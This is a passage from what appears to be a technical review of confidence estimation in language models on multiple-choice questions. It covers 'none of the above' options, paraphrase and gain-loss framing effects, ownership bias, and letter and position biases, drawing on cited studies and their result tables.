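Accuracy hardly changed because the model was still choosing among the same answers. Much of the gain in ranking on TruthfulQA probably comes from the new score, which avoids dispersion because listing both "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" should not raise $p_{\text{none}}$. But the score is a single number for the whole list, so if the list contains both Canberra and Sydney and the model picks Sydney, $p_{\text{none}}$ should be low and the wrong answer gets a high confidence.

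Ranking stayed at chance on the summaries. The prompt asked for "the most concise and comprehensive summary", and one of the four is always the best, so it is unclear what rejecting them all would mean. Factual questions don't have this problem, because all four answers can be false.

### When "none of the above" is the right answer

Kadavath and colleagues had found much less encouraging results a year earlier. They used MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and replaced the last of the four options with "none of the above", which became the correct answer wherever the last option had been right. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened, especially for that option. Even the largest model gave it too little probability, and adding five or twenty worked examples to the prompt did not help.

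Some of those questions may not suit a "none of the above" option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give the example of a question whose right answer is "a fetus". Without that answer, "an embryo", the previous stage of development, looks close enough to choose. They used GPT-4o to filter out such questions, then tested 28 models, which reasoned step by step before answering. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% on the original questions to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer.

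Tam and colleagues describe this as a fall of 30–50%, measured in percentage points. The average loss was 39 points, or 53% of the original accuracy, and 20 of the 28 models lost between 30 and 50 points. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 80.2% to 20.6%.

The figures by subject are less clear. The abstract gives a drop in accuracy of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while the main text gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. The two pairs would be compatible if the first were in percentage points and the second relative to the original accuracy, but the paper doesn't specify this. Either way, the larger drop in business ethics makes sense, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and check whether it is listed, whereas in business ethics it has to judge each option.

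Tam and colleagues measured confidence only for GPT-4o-mini, using the probability it gave its chosen letter, and did not report an expected calibration error (ECE). When "none of the above" became the right answer, the model's average confidence fell by only about 3 points, while its accuracy fell by 40. The two figures come from different prompts, since the model answered without reasoning in the confidence test, but the gap is too wide for this difference to matter much.

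Preference training (DPO) on questions that included "none of the above" raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing "none of the above" more often.

### Choosing the least incorrect option

One explanation for these failures is that models rank the options without deciding whether any of them is right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* and tested it on questions that a model had answered correctly under every order of the options. When they replaced the right answer on the MMLU questions with "none of the above", Llama 3 70B chose that option 22.6% of the time and GPT-4o 60.3%. GPT-4o did no better when they used meaningless text instead and told it that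 it could reply "no answer".

They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the right answers but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones, although it had never chosen those wrong options from the list. This fits the hypothesis, but a general tendency to answer "true" could also explain it.

Two further tests used questions the models had answered wrongly. When asked to select every option they considered correct, the models included the right one 79–94% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many options they selected, since a model that selected all of them would score 100%. In the other test, meaningless text replaced the wrong option a model had chosen, and the model then chose the right answer in 31–58% of cases. Guessing among the three remaining options would give about a third, so the lower results are weak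 evidence that the right answer was the model's second choice.

The experiments show that consistently choosing an option is different from believing it, at least in models from 2023 and 2024. They don't establish that models only ever rank the options.

### Results from 2026

The best recent models choose this option far more often. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, after removing the right answer from two in five questions. In one version, every question listed "none of these" as an option. In another, the option was not listed, but the instruction allowed the model to answer "none". Most of the models answered without reasoning first. The table shows how often, in per cent, six of the eleven models rejected the list.

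| Model | Option listed, right answer missing | Option listed, right answer present | Instruction only, right answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.7 | 18.0 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.0 | 27.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.3 | 13.9 | 50.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.0 | 13.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.8 | 10.9 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.3 | 18.9 | 2.5 |

The old problem was that models accepted bad lists, but the two Gemini models now more often err by rejecting good ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted only about 10% of the bad lists but rejected 18% of the good ones. It got 95.5% of QuALITY questions right in their ordinary form, so it could probably have answered most of the questions it declined. The smaller open models still accept about half of the bad lists, and Qwen3-8B almost never rejects one unless "none of the above" is among the options.

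The result also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. When Munot added "none of the above" to lists with no correct choice, the three decision models selected it for 93–100% of the lists of unrelated choices, 79–88% of the lists of passages gathered for the same question, and only 7–37% of the legal cases. In Abdallah and colleagues' test with one famous wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct "none of the above" 3.2% of the time and the famous name 67.5%. Candidates sampled from a model are by construction plausible to that model, so they probably belong with the harder lists.

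Models are better at noticing that the right answer is missing when they know what it is. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right answers from questions about videos and added "none of the above". Models chose it more often for questions they had originally answered correctly. But sampled lists often lack the right answer because the model doesn't know it. Tests in which an experimenter removes the right answer are therefore likely to overstate how often models would choose "none of the above" when a sampled list lacks the right answer.

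The same study found that reasoning about each option in turn raised Qwen3-VL's use of "none of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%. But the average reply grew from 8 tokens to 1,057, and accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

### Why a neglected option can still rank questions

Ren and colleagues' gain and Kadavath and colleagues' loss are compatible because the two experiments had different requirements for "none of the above". In Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, the option had to get a higher probability than every other letter whenever it was right, while in Ren and colleagues' experiment its probability only had to be higher for bad lists than for good ones.

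Suppose a model gives "none of the above" a probability of 2% when the list contains the right answer and 8% when it doesn't. The model will never choose that option, so it will get every question wrong when the right answer is missing. The probability is also badly calibrated, since it should be close to 100% in those cases. But a threshold of 5% still separates the two kinds of list perfectly.

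Eltahir and colleagues' results support this reading. All eleven models chose "none of these" more often when the right answer was missing, including those that accepted more than half of the lists without it. The choice alone, without any probability, therefore gives some information about whether a list contains the right answer. If a rejected list scores 0 and any other list scores 1, the chance that a list with the right answer outscores one without it, counting ties as half, is between 0.65 and 0.86, depending on the model. The underlying probabilities could do better, because they would also separate lists that tie on the choice alone.

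The newer studies are only indirect evidence, since they mostly count choices and do not use $p_{\text{none}}$ to rank questions. The direct evidence still comes from one 2023 model on one set of questions. The method may also be difficult to apply to current assistants, because many put nearly all their probability on one letter, which can leave $p_{\text{none}}$ extremely small. It might still be useful for ranking questions, but only if the provider returns it, which OpenAI's interface did not always do for GPT-3.

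A designer with labelled cases should therefore use them to set a threshold on $p_{\text{none}}$ rather than wait for the model to choose "none of the above". Ren and colleagues also combined $p_{\text{none}}$ with a second score. They asked PaLM-2 separately whether its selected answer was correct, then subtracted $p_{\text{none}}$ from the probability of "yes". This raised Calibration-AUC from 73.76 to 75.34 on TruthfulQA but made no real difference on the summaries.

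### What each wording asks

"None of the above" means that every listed answer is wrong. "An option not listed here", the wording in the robot planner that preceded Ren and colleagues' work, also implies that a right answer exists elsewhere. "I don't know" describes the model's knowledge. A model asked for Australia's capital and given only Sydney and Melbourne should choose "none of the above" if it knows the answer is Canberra, because "I don't know" would be false. If it is unsure whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney, "I don't know" is the accurate choice.

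Models respond differently even to wordings that mean nearly the same thing. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared "none of the above" with "something else" as the last option on mathematics problems. When the last of five options was always right, GPT-3.5 scored 32.33% with "none of the above" and 16.67% with "something else". With eleven options, the scores were almost equal, at 12.00% and 11.33%. Tam and colleagues found that "answer not found" was the worst-performing wording in all three models they tested. GPT-4o-mini chose it 38% of the time when it was right, compared with 48% for "none of the above".

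"I don't know" seems to be harder for models to choose. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right answers, includes a method in which the model keeps selecting options until it chooses one that means stop. When the stopping option was "I don't know", three small open models tended to select too many answers, and they found the exact right set 1–2 points less often than with "none of the above". These comparisons measure how often models choose a wording correctly, but they don't show which wording gives the best ranking.

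*Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses "All other options are wrong" to replace the text of an answer the model has already chosen, under the same letter, rather than adding it as an extra option. If the model chose A and still chooses A after the replacement, its fidelity to the original answer is high. If it switches to C, the researchers remove C and ask again, repeating this until the model returns to A. In the resulting chain, such as A→C, each answer gets twice the weight of the next, so A has a fidelity of 2/3 and C has 1/3.

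The method samples ten answers to the question, builds a chain for each different answer, and averages the fidelities, weighting each chain by how often its first answer appeared. The confidence in answer $a$ is then

$$\text{Conf}(a) = (1 - U)\,F(a)$$

where $F(a)$ is the average fidelity and $U$ is the entropy of the ten samples, scaled so that 0 means complete agreement and 1 an even spread over all the options. Suppose eight samples out of ten choose A and two choose C, with four options on the list. $U$ is then 0.36. If the chain for C is C→A, the confidence in A is 0.55 when the model stays with A after the replacement and 0.38 when it moves to C.

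For Llama 2 13B, the method averaged an ECE of 0.076 over four datasets, compared with 0.185 for letter probabilities. For GPT-4-Turbo, confidence stated in numbers or words was better calibrated on three of the four datasets.

Zhang and colleagues limit the method to questions with a known set of answers. It would be risky on a sampled list, which may omit the correct answer. Suppose the question asks for Australia's capital, the list contains only Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane, and the model chooses Sydney. The method then replaces "Sydney" with "all other options are wrong", which is true. A model that correctly rejects the other three cities will keep choosing the same letter, and the method will count this as high fidelity to Sydney.

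## How the wording of questions and options changes the confidence

Paraphrasing the question, the instruction or an option without changing its meaning should ideally leave a model's confidence unchanged. For example, a model should be as confident in the answer "Canberra" when the question is "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" as when it is "What is the capital of Australia?"

Changing the stated source of an answer should change the model's confidence only if the source is evidence about whether the answer is right, as when a doctor names a diagnosis.

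A third wording change is to describe the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. "200 of 600 people are saved" and "400 of 600 people die" leave the same number alive, so an ideal model would give the option the same probability under both descriptions. Many of these problems have no right answer, so the probability reflects a preference. Researchers can test whether it stays the same under both descriptions, but not whether it is calibrated.

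### Three tests of a confidence estimate

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, propose three tests, none of which requires knowing which answers are right. Robustness is steadiness when the instruction changes and the answer does not. If $c_{i,m}$ is the confidence in the answer to question $i$ under the $m$-th wording of the instruction, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Std}\left(c_{i,1}, \dots, c_{i,M}\right)$$

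counting only the wordings that lead to an equivalent answer. Stability uses the same formula with a fixed prompt and several sampled answers that mean the same thing, such as "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra". Sensitivity is the opposite demand, that the confidence should change when the meaning does. It takes the largest and the smallest group of equivalent answers to a question and computes

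$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\Delta_i(\text{largest}, \text{smallest}) - \Delta_i(\text{largest}, \text{largest})\right|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average difference in confidence between answers from the two groups named.

A simulation shows why calibration can't replace these tests. Xia and colleagues gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a random difficulty and ten answers, each right with a probability set by that difficulty. One estimator reported this probability for every answer to the question. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 and its Calibration-AUC was 0.83, yet its sensitivity was zero. If the ten answers included both Canberra and Sydney, both would get the same number. This score helps a system decide which questions to attempt but not which candidate to pick. The probability of "none of the above" also can't distinguish between the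 candidates in a list.

The researchers then compared ten methods on eleven models and four sets of open-ended questions. The table gives averages over the models for six of the methods on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Method | ECE | Calibration-AUC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Probe on the question | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
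| Sequence likelihood | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Probe on the answer | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

The two methods with the lowest ECE barely react to a change of answer. The probe on the question is insensitive because it is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question, before any answer exists. Stated confidence is almost as insensitive, even though the model has the answer in its context. The probe on the answer, which reads the state at the answer's last token, has the highest sensitivity but also the lowest robustness.

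The high robustness scores are less reassuring than they look. A score of 0.94 means that confidence typically varies by 0.06 around its average, so an answer averaging 0.80 will often fall below a threshold of 0.75 or rise above one of 0.85. Xia and colleagues also tested only very mild changes, keeping the question fixed and rewording the instruction, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question".

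They did not test letter probabilities, which have some sensitivity by construction because two options on a list cannot both get 0.9. But the sensitivity formula takes an absolute difference, so a method that was always more confident in the wrong answer, Sydney, than in the right one, Canberra, would also pass.

### Paraphrases of the question and the instruction

Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, reworded questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and found that the models' option probabilities shifted. They measured the effect with conformal prediction, which uses labelled past cases to set a threshold for keeping options, so that the kept set contains the right answer at a chosen rate. When the probabilities are unstable, the method has to keep more options.

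One remedy is to average each option's probability over a set $B(x)$ of paraphrases of the question $x$:

$$\bar{p}_y(x) = \frac{1}{|B(x)|} \sum_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} p_y(\tilde{x})$$

The full method also averages over paraphrases, but it replaces the letter probabilities with those of a small classifier trained on the model's internal states and labelled questions. Its sets of options were up to two to four times smaller than those from raw letter probabilities. Most of that reduction came from the classifier, while the paraphrases mainly made the result more stable under rewording. Averaging letter probabilities over paraphrases without the classifier should therefore improve stability but not shrink the sets much.

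A threshold can also become unreliable if users word new questions differently from the labelled cases, because those cases no longer represent the new ones. Xin and colleagues prove that their method keeps its guarantee if paraphrasing a paraphrase yields the same spread of wordings as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasing tools may not meet this condition exactly, but in the experiments the sets still contained the right option at close to the chosen rate.

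Other studies found that paraphrasing had little effect. *I-CALM* (2026), the paper on teaching models to abstain, tested GPT-4o mini on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Within each subject, the confidence intervals for expected calibration error (ECE) overlapped across paraphrased prompts. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that its estimates were largely stable under ordinary paraphrases, but not when the same evidence was reordered.

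These results are compatible with those of Xin and colleagues because ECE is an average over many questions. If a paraphrase raises confidence on some questions and lowers it on others, ECE may hardly change, even though a system that acts only when confidence is above a threshold treats many questions differently.

An instruction that changes the expected form of the answer matters far more than a paraphrase. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and measured the geometric mean of their token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the score was below the model's accuracy in 18 after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original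 prompt. Calibration-AUC rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the original prompt, so the prompt changed the ranking of the answers as well as their scores.

Most of the difference appeared once the prompt asked only for a short guess. This is probably because a model given a bare question tends to reply in a full sentence, so it gives little probability to a reply that begins with "Canberra". Lettered options reduce this problem by fixing the form of the reply, provided the model recognizes that it should begin with a letter.

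### Longer and more specific options

The candidate answers that a model samples rarely match in style. One may be "Canberra" and another "Sydney, the country's largest city and main port". Researchers have done little to measure how such differences affect confidence, and most controlled experiments report only accuracy.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how wording changes confidence when scores are based on an option's full text. It compared the log-likelihood of each option as written with that of its best paraphrase. For a one-billion-parameter model on an easy science test, the paraphrase raised the log-likelihood of right options by an average of 1.50 and wrong ones by 1.79, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On a harder test in Spanish, right options gained 1.83 and wrong ones 1.71, and accuracy rose by 4.0 points.

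The boosts nearly cancel because every option gets one. They may not cancel in a sampled list, where one candidate may happen to be phrased naturally and another awkwardly. Adding 1.6 to an option's natural log-probability multiplies its probability by about five, which would move one of two evenly matched options from 50% to 83%. Letter probabilities should be less affected by phrasing because they don't include the likelihood of the option's text, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

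In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the length of a single option in lettered questions. They told GPT-4o to lengthen the options without hinting at the answer, then replaced either the right option or one wrong option with its longer version. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
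| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.8 | 93.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

All the models favored the longer option, and the smallest did so drastically. GPT-4o was given the right answer when it rewrote the questions, so some may contain hints, although a manual check of 100 rewritten questions found a problem in only one. Hints cannot explain why the models also chose wrong options more often when those options were longer. When a model switches to an option because it is longer, that option must have become the most probable, so the model's confidence changed too. The study does not report how much it changed, and the models tested date from 2024.

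*GreekMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Greek, finds almost no correlation between confidence and question length. We can infer little from this about option length, because all the options share the same question, whereas a long option competes with short ones.

Adding detail to an answer should never raise confidence in it. "Canberra, founded in 1913" cannot be more probable than "Canberra", because it is true only if both parts are true. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on Jev, one of the decision models in Munot's study. They asked Jev which was more probable, that a person had a certain occupation, or that the person had that occupation and also belonged to an activist group.

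In the well-known version of this problem, Jev gave the shorter, correct statement a probability of about 90% on average. In a rewritten version, it gave the correct statement 2–3% and chose the more detailed one in all 500 responses. Across 30 further scenarios, it made this mistake 54% of the time, always in nine scenarios and never in eleven. A detailed candidate can therefore get a higher probability than the plain statement it contains, but nothing yet shows how often this happens with ordinary language models and factual answers. There appear to be no comparable tests of hedging, such as "probably Canberra" against "Canberra".

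### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer appears in the assistant's turn or the user's. They took MMLU questions and placed each of the four options once in the assistant's turn, as if the model had chosen it, and once in the user's message. Each time, they asked the model how confident it was in that option. Because every option appeared in both places, where it appeared carried no information about whether it was right, and an ideal confidence would have been the same in both.

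All six open models were more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn instead of in the user's message. The table shows the average increases in confidence and ECE. The last column gives the results of repeating the confidence test with GPT-5.2.

| How the model gave its confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points |
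| A stated percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points |

The averages combine models with very different gaps. With stated percentages, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The pattern also held on mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, usually with smaller gaps.

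Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and contrast it with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because the user's message presented a question and an answer without insisting that the answer was right. The prompts for stated percentages also differed in wording as well as speaker. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may explain part of the effect.

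They propose moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. This lowers ECE, but the reduction is weaker evidence for the remedy than it seems. They scored all four options of each question, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right. The confidences in the four options added up to 198–315% when the answer was in the model's turn and 135–243% when it was in the user's. Average confidence was therefore far above 25% in both cases, and any change that lowered confidence across the board would reduce ECE. The bias was largely the same for right and wrong answers, so there is little reason to expect the remedy to improve how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

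Kim and Kang found a related preference using prompts that didn't say who wrote the answer. The models' stated confidence was biased towards their own wrong answers and differed little between a correct answer and another model's plausible mistake. Moving an answer to the user's turn cannot remove a preference that comes from the answer's content.

A lettered list of candidates already partly follows the advice, because the options appear in the user's message with no author attached. The conversational format has a limited effect on calibration here. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared letter probabilities in the post-trained models with and without the markers that separate conversation turns. Adding the markers raised ECE by 2.7 points on average, compared with 13.1 points for post-training itself.

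### Gains and losses

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to prefer a certain outcome when a problem is worded in terms of gains and a gamble when it is worded in terms of losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four such problems, each in both wordings. One option was certain to keep a third of what was at risk, such as 200 of 600 people, and the other kept either everything or nothing. The models replied with a single letter, without reasoning first, and the safe option appeared in a random position.

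In some runs, the models could first read up to four cards with more details about the options. The table shows the percentage of the time they chose the safe option, and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |
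| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |

The experiment counted the models' choices, but because the models ran at a temperature of 1, the gaps of 27 to 79 points are also rough estimates of how far the wording moved the probabilities of the answer letters.

The cards helped most models, though not necessarily by making them less sensitive to wording. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, which pushes a model towards the safe option under either description. The cards also described outcomes as both gains and losses. Without cards, even ordinary paraphrases that kept the gain or loss wording changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, so a framing effect measured with one set of sentences is a poor predictor of the effect with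 another.

Chandramouli and Gernand concede that the two wordings of their outbreak scenario are not quite equivalent, since "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. That scenario accounted for nearly all of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after the models had read cards.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) states the probability of either an event or its exact complement, such as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding, so both wordings give the same information. Its benchmark has 240 decisions in health, finance, careers and law, each with a success probability of 20, 40, 60 or 80%. Seven models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

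The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. If a system passes uncertain cases to a person, the wording can therefore determine whether anyone reviews the case.

Self-rated confidence differed by 0.70 points on average between the two wordings and tended to be higher under loss wording. The difference was largest when the chance of success was 20%. Some of the difference arises because the wording can also change the recommendation, so a model that moves from "uncertain" to "no" is rating its confidence in a different answer. Human readers saw no significant difference in how certain the two replies sounded.

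Stating both probabilities in every prompt nearly removed the effect of wording. In a test with three of the models, it cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which repeated runs of the same prompt disagreed. Telling the models to ignore the wording reduced the rate only to 22.8%.

Reasoning models may be less affected. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were largely insensitive to the order of the options and to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. Chandramouli and Gernand cite this finding but tested no reasoning models. Yet in the advice benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 32.6% of cases, and GPT-5 in 33.4%.

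The tasks probably explain the difference. Ge and colleagues used three pairs of gambles with stated payoffs. The model had to choose one gamble from each pair and could calculate which was worth more. When a model advises on a medical treatment, it has no such calculation to make and can always answer "uncertain". A change in wording may therefore almost never reverse a reasoning model's choice but still affect how readily the model commits to one.

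### When frame and order interact

Imperatrice and colleagues varied wording and order together in a framing test. They gave Jev a certain option and a risky one with the same expected value, framed the options as gains or losses, and listed either one first. They collected 250 responses for each of the four combinations in a classic scenario, and again in an edited one.

In the edited scenario, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, so the choices alone show no framing effect. But the loss wording lowered the risky option's probability by 14.22 percentage points when the certain option came first and by 7.11 when the risky option came first.

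The levels behind these changes follow from the confidence that Jev reports. With two options, it equals twice the larger probability minus 1, so a reported confidence of 32% means 66% for the certain option and 34% for the risky one. Applying this to the published confidences gives the risky option's approximate probability, in per cent:

| Order | Gain wording | Loss wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
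| Certain option first | 34 | 20 | −14 |
| Risky option first | 28.5 | 21.5 | −7 |

The effects of wording and order interact. If they simply added up, the two changes would be equal. The log-odds of the risky option also fall about twice as far in the first row as in the second, so the difference is not an artefact of measuring in percentage points. Moving the risky option to first place lowers its probability by about 5.5 points under gain wording but raises it by about 1.5 points under loss wording.

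An experiment that always lists the certain option first would therefore measure a framing effect twice as large as one that always lists it second. If the order changed along with the wording, the result would mix the two effects, giving a fall of 12.5 points (from 34 to 21.5) or 8.5 (from 28.5 to 20). Randomizing the positions, as in Chandramouli and Gernand's study, gives a fair average, here about 10.7 points, but hides the effect of order unless the researchers also report each order separately.

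In the classic scenario, the loss wording *raised* the risky option's probability, by 32.49 points with the certain option first and 36.14 with the risky option first. Subtracting a fixed framing effect estimated on one scenario would therefore make the estimates for the other worse. Because there was only one scenario of each kind, the repeated responses show that the effects are reliable for these texts, but not how large they are in general.

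Effects of this size can change what a system does even when the preferred option stays the same. In the edited scenario, the certain option had about 66% or 71.5% under gain wording, depending on the order, and about 80% or 78.5% under loss wording. A system that asks a person unless an option exceeds 75% would ask under gain wording and act alone under loss wording.

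## Why option order changes letter probabilities

Moving an option from the top of a list to the bottom changes its position and, because the letters normally stay in alphabetical order, its letter. Either change can alter the option's probability. A model may assign extra probability to the letter A whichever option it labels, or to the first option whatever its letter. An order effect is any change in answer or confidence caused only by rearranging the options, so it can come from position, letter, or both.

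### Preference for a letter or for a place

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Llama 30B's accuracy on MMLU was 68.2% when every right answer was moved to A and 41.2% when every right answer was moved to D. GPT-3.5 did best with the right answers at C (74.2%) and worst at D (60.9%).

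To find the cause, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. They also tried lists without letters, where GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option. The table shows how much the model's accuracy varied with the right answer's letter, or with the right answer's position when there were no letters. Figures are standard deviations in percentage points, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

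| List | MMLU | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling hardly changed the bias between letters, while removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Because shuffling spreads each letter across all positions, a bias caused by position should have largely disappeared from the comparison between letters. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a preference for certain letters, and found the preference for positions weaker and less regular. However, without letters, a pronounced bias remained in Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, and in two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on MMLU and ARC.

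The test without letters is the weaker of the two because it also changes how the model gives its answer. GPT-3.5 had to write a whole option instead of one letter, and for the open models the researchers compared length-normalised likelihoods of the options.

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, found nearly the opposite for the stronger models of the time. They asked each question twice and counted how often the chosen answer changed. In one test they reversed the letters but left the answers in place, and in another they reversed the list but kept each answer with its letter. PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to position than to letter in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3.5 changed 24.2% of its answers when the letters were reversed and 31.0% when the list was.

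The Llama 2 models did not follow this pattern, and their results on WinoGrande, a set of two-option questions, show that the causes can be very different. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the chosen answer changed.

| Model | Letters swapped, answers stay in place | Places swapped, answers keep their letters | Answers swapped, letters stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.27 | 96.57 | 100.00 |
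| Llama 2 13B | 88.67 | 3.84 | 99.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.30 | 20.08 | 100.00 |

A model that always chose the same position would score 0, 100 and 100, and one that always chose the same letter would score 100, 0 and 100. The 7B model chose almost entirely by position and the 13B model almost entirely by letter, though they belong to the same family. An ordinary rearrangement of the options, shown in the last column, doesn't distinguish the two preferences because both score 100.

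The two studies' conclusions about GPT-3.5 conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different versions of the model and measured different things. Zheng and colleagues' standard deviation detects a preference only if it goes in the same direction on most questions, whereas Wei and colleagues' count also includes preferences whose direction varies between questions. GPT-3.5 could therefore have had a consistent letter preference and a place preference that changed more answers but mostly cancelled out in the average.

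Newer evidence suggests a larger role for position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models the options of Ukrainian legal questions without the questions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option about 9% of the time with all three types of label. It chose the last option 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. The paper concludes that the bias depends more on position than on the label. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position or label.

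But all three sets of labels were in their usual order, so a preference for the last label in a familiar series would look the same as a preference for the last position. Zheng and colleagues had also tried lower-case letters and digits, found no marked reduction in the bias, and still attributed it mainly to the labels. Separating the two explanations requires labels that are out of order. Munot used random labels on lists of identical answers, and two of the three decision models still strongly favoured the first copy, which must be a preference for position.

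Position also matters when models write multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models put the right answer first more often when the options had no letters.

In an ordinary list, A always comes first and B second, so any measured letter preference includes any preference for position. Below, "letter preference" means the two combined.

### A simple model of the bias

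The simplest account is that an option's log score is the sum of a score for its content and a preference for its letter. For option $o$ at letter $\ell$,

$$s(o, \ell) = c(o) + b(\ell), \qquad p(o, \ell) \propto e^{c(o)}\, e^{b(\ell)}$$

The letter preference multiplies the odds because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. Zheng and colleagues assume the same in their method for removing the preference.

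Suppose a question has two options, X and Y. Based on content alone, the model's odds for X over Y are 1.5 to 1, so its confidence in X would be 60%. The model also has a letter preference that doubles the odds of whichever option is labelled A. If X is labelled A, its odds become 3 to 1 and the confidence in X is 75%. If X is labelled B, its odds become 1.5 to 2, so the confidence in X is 43% and the model chooses Y.

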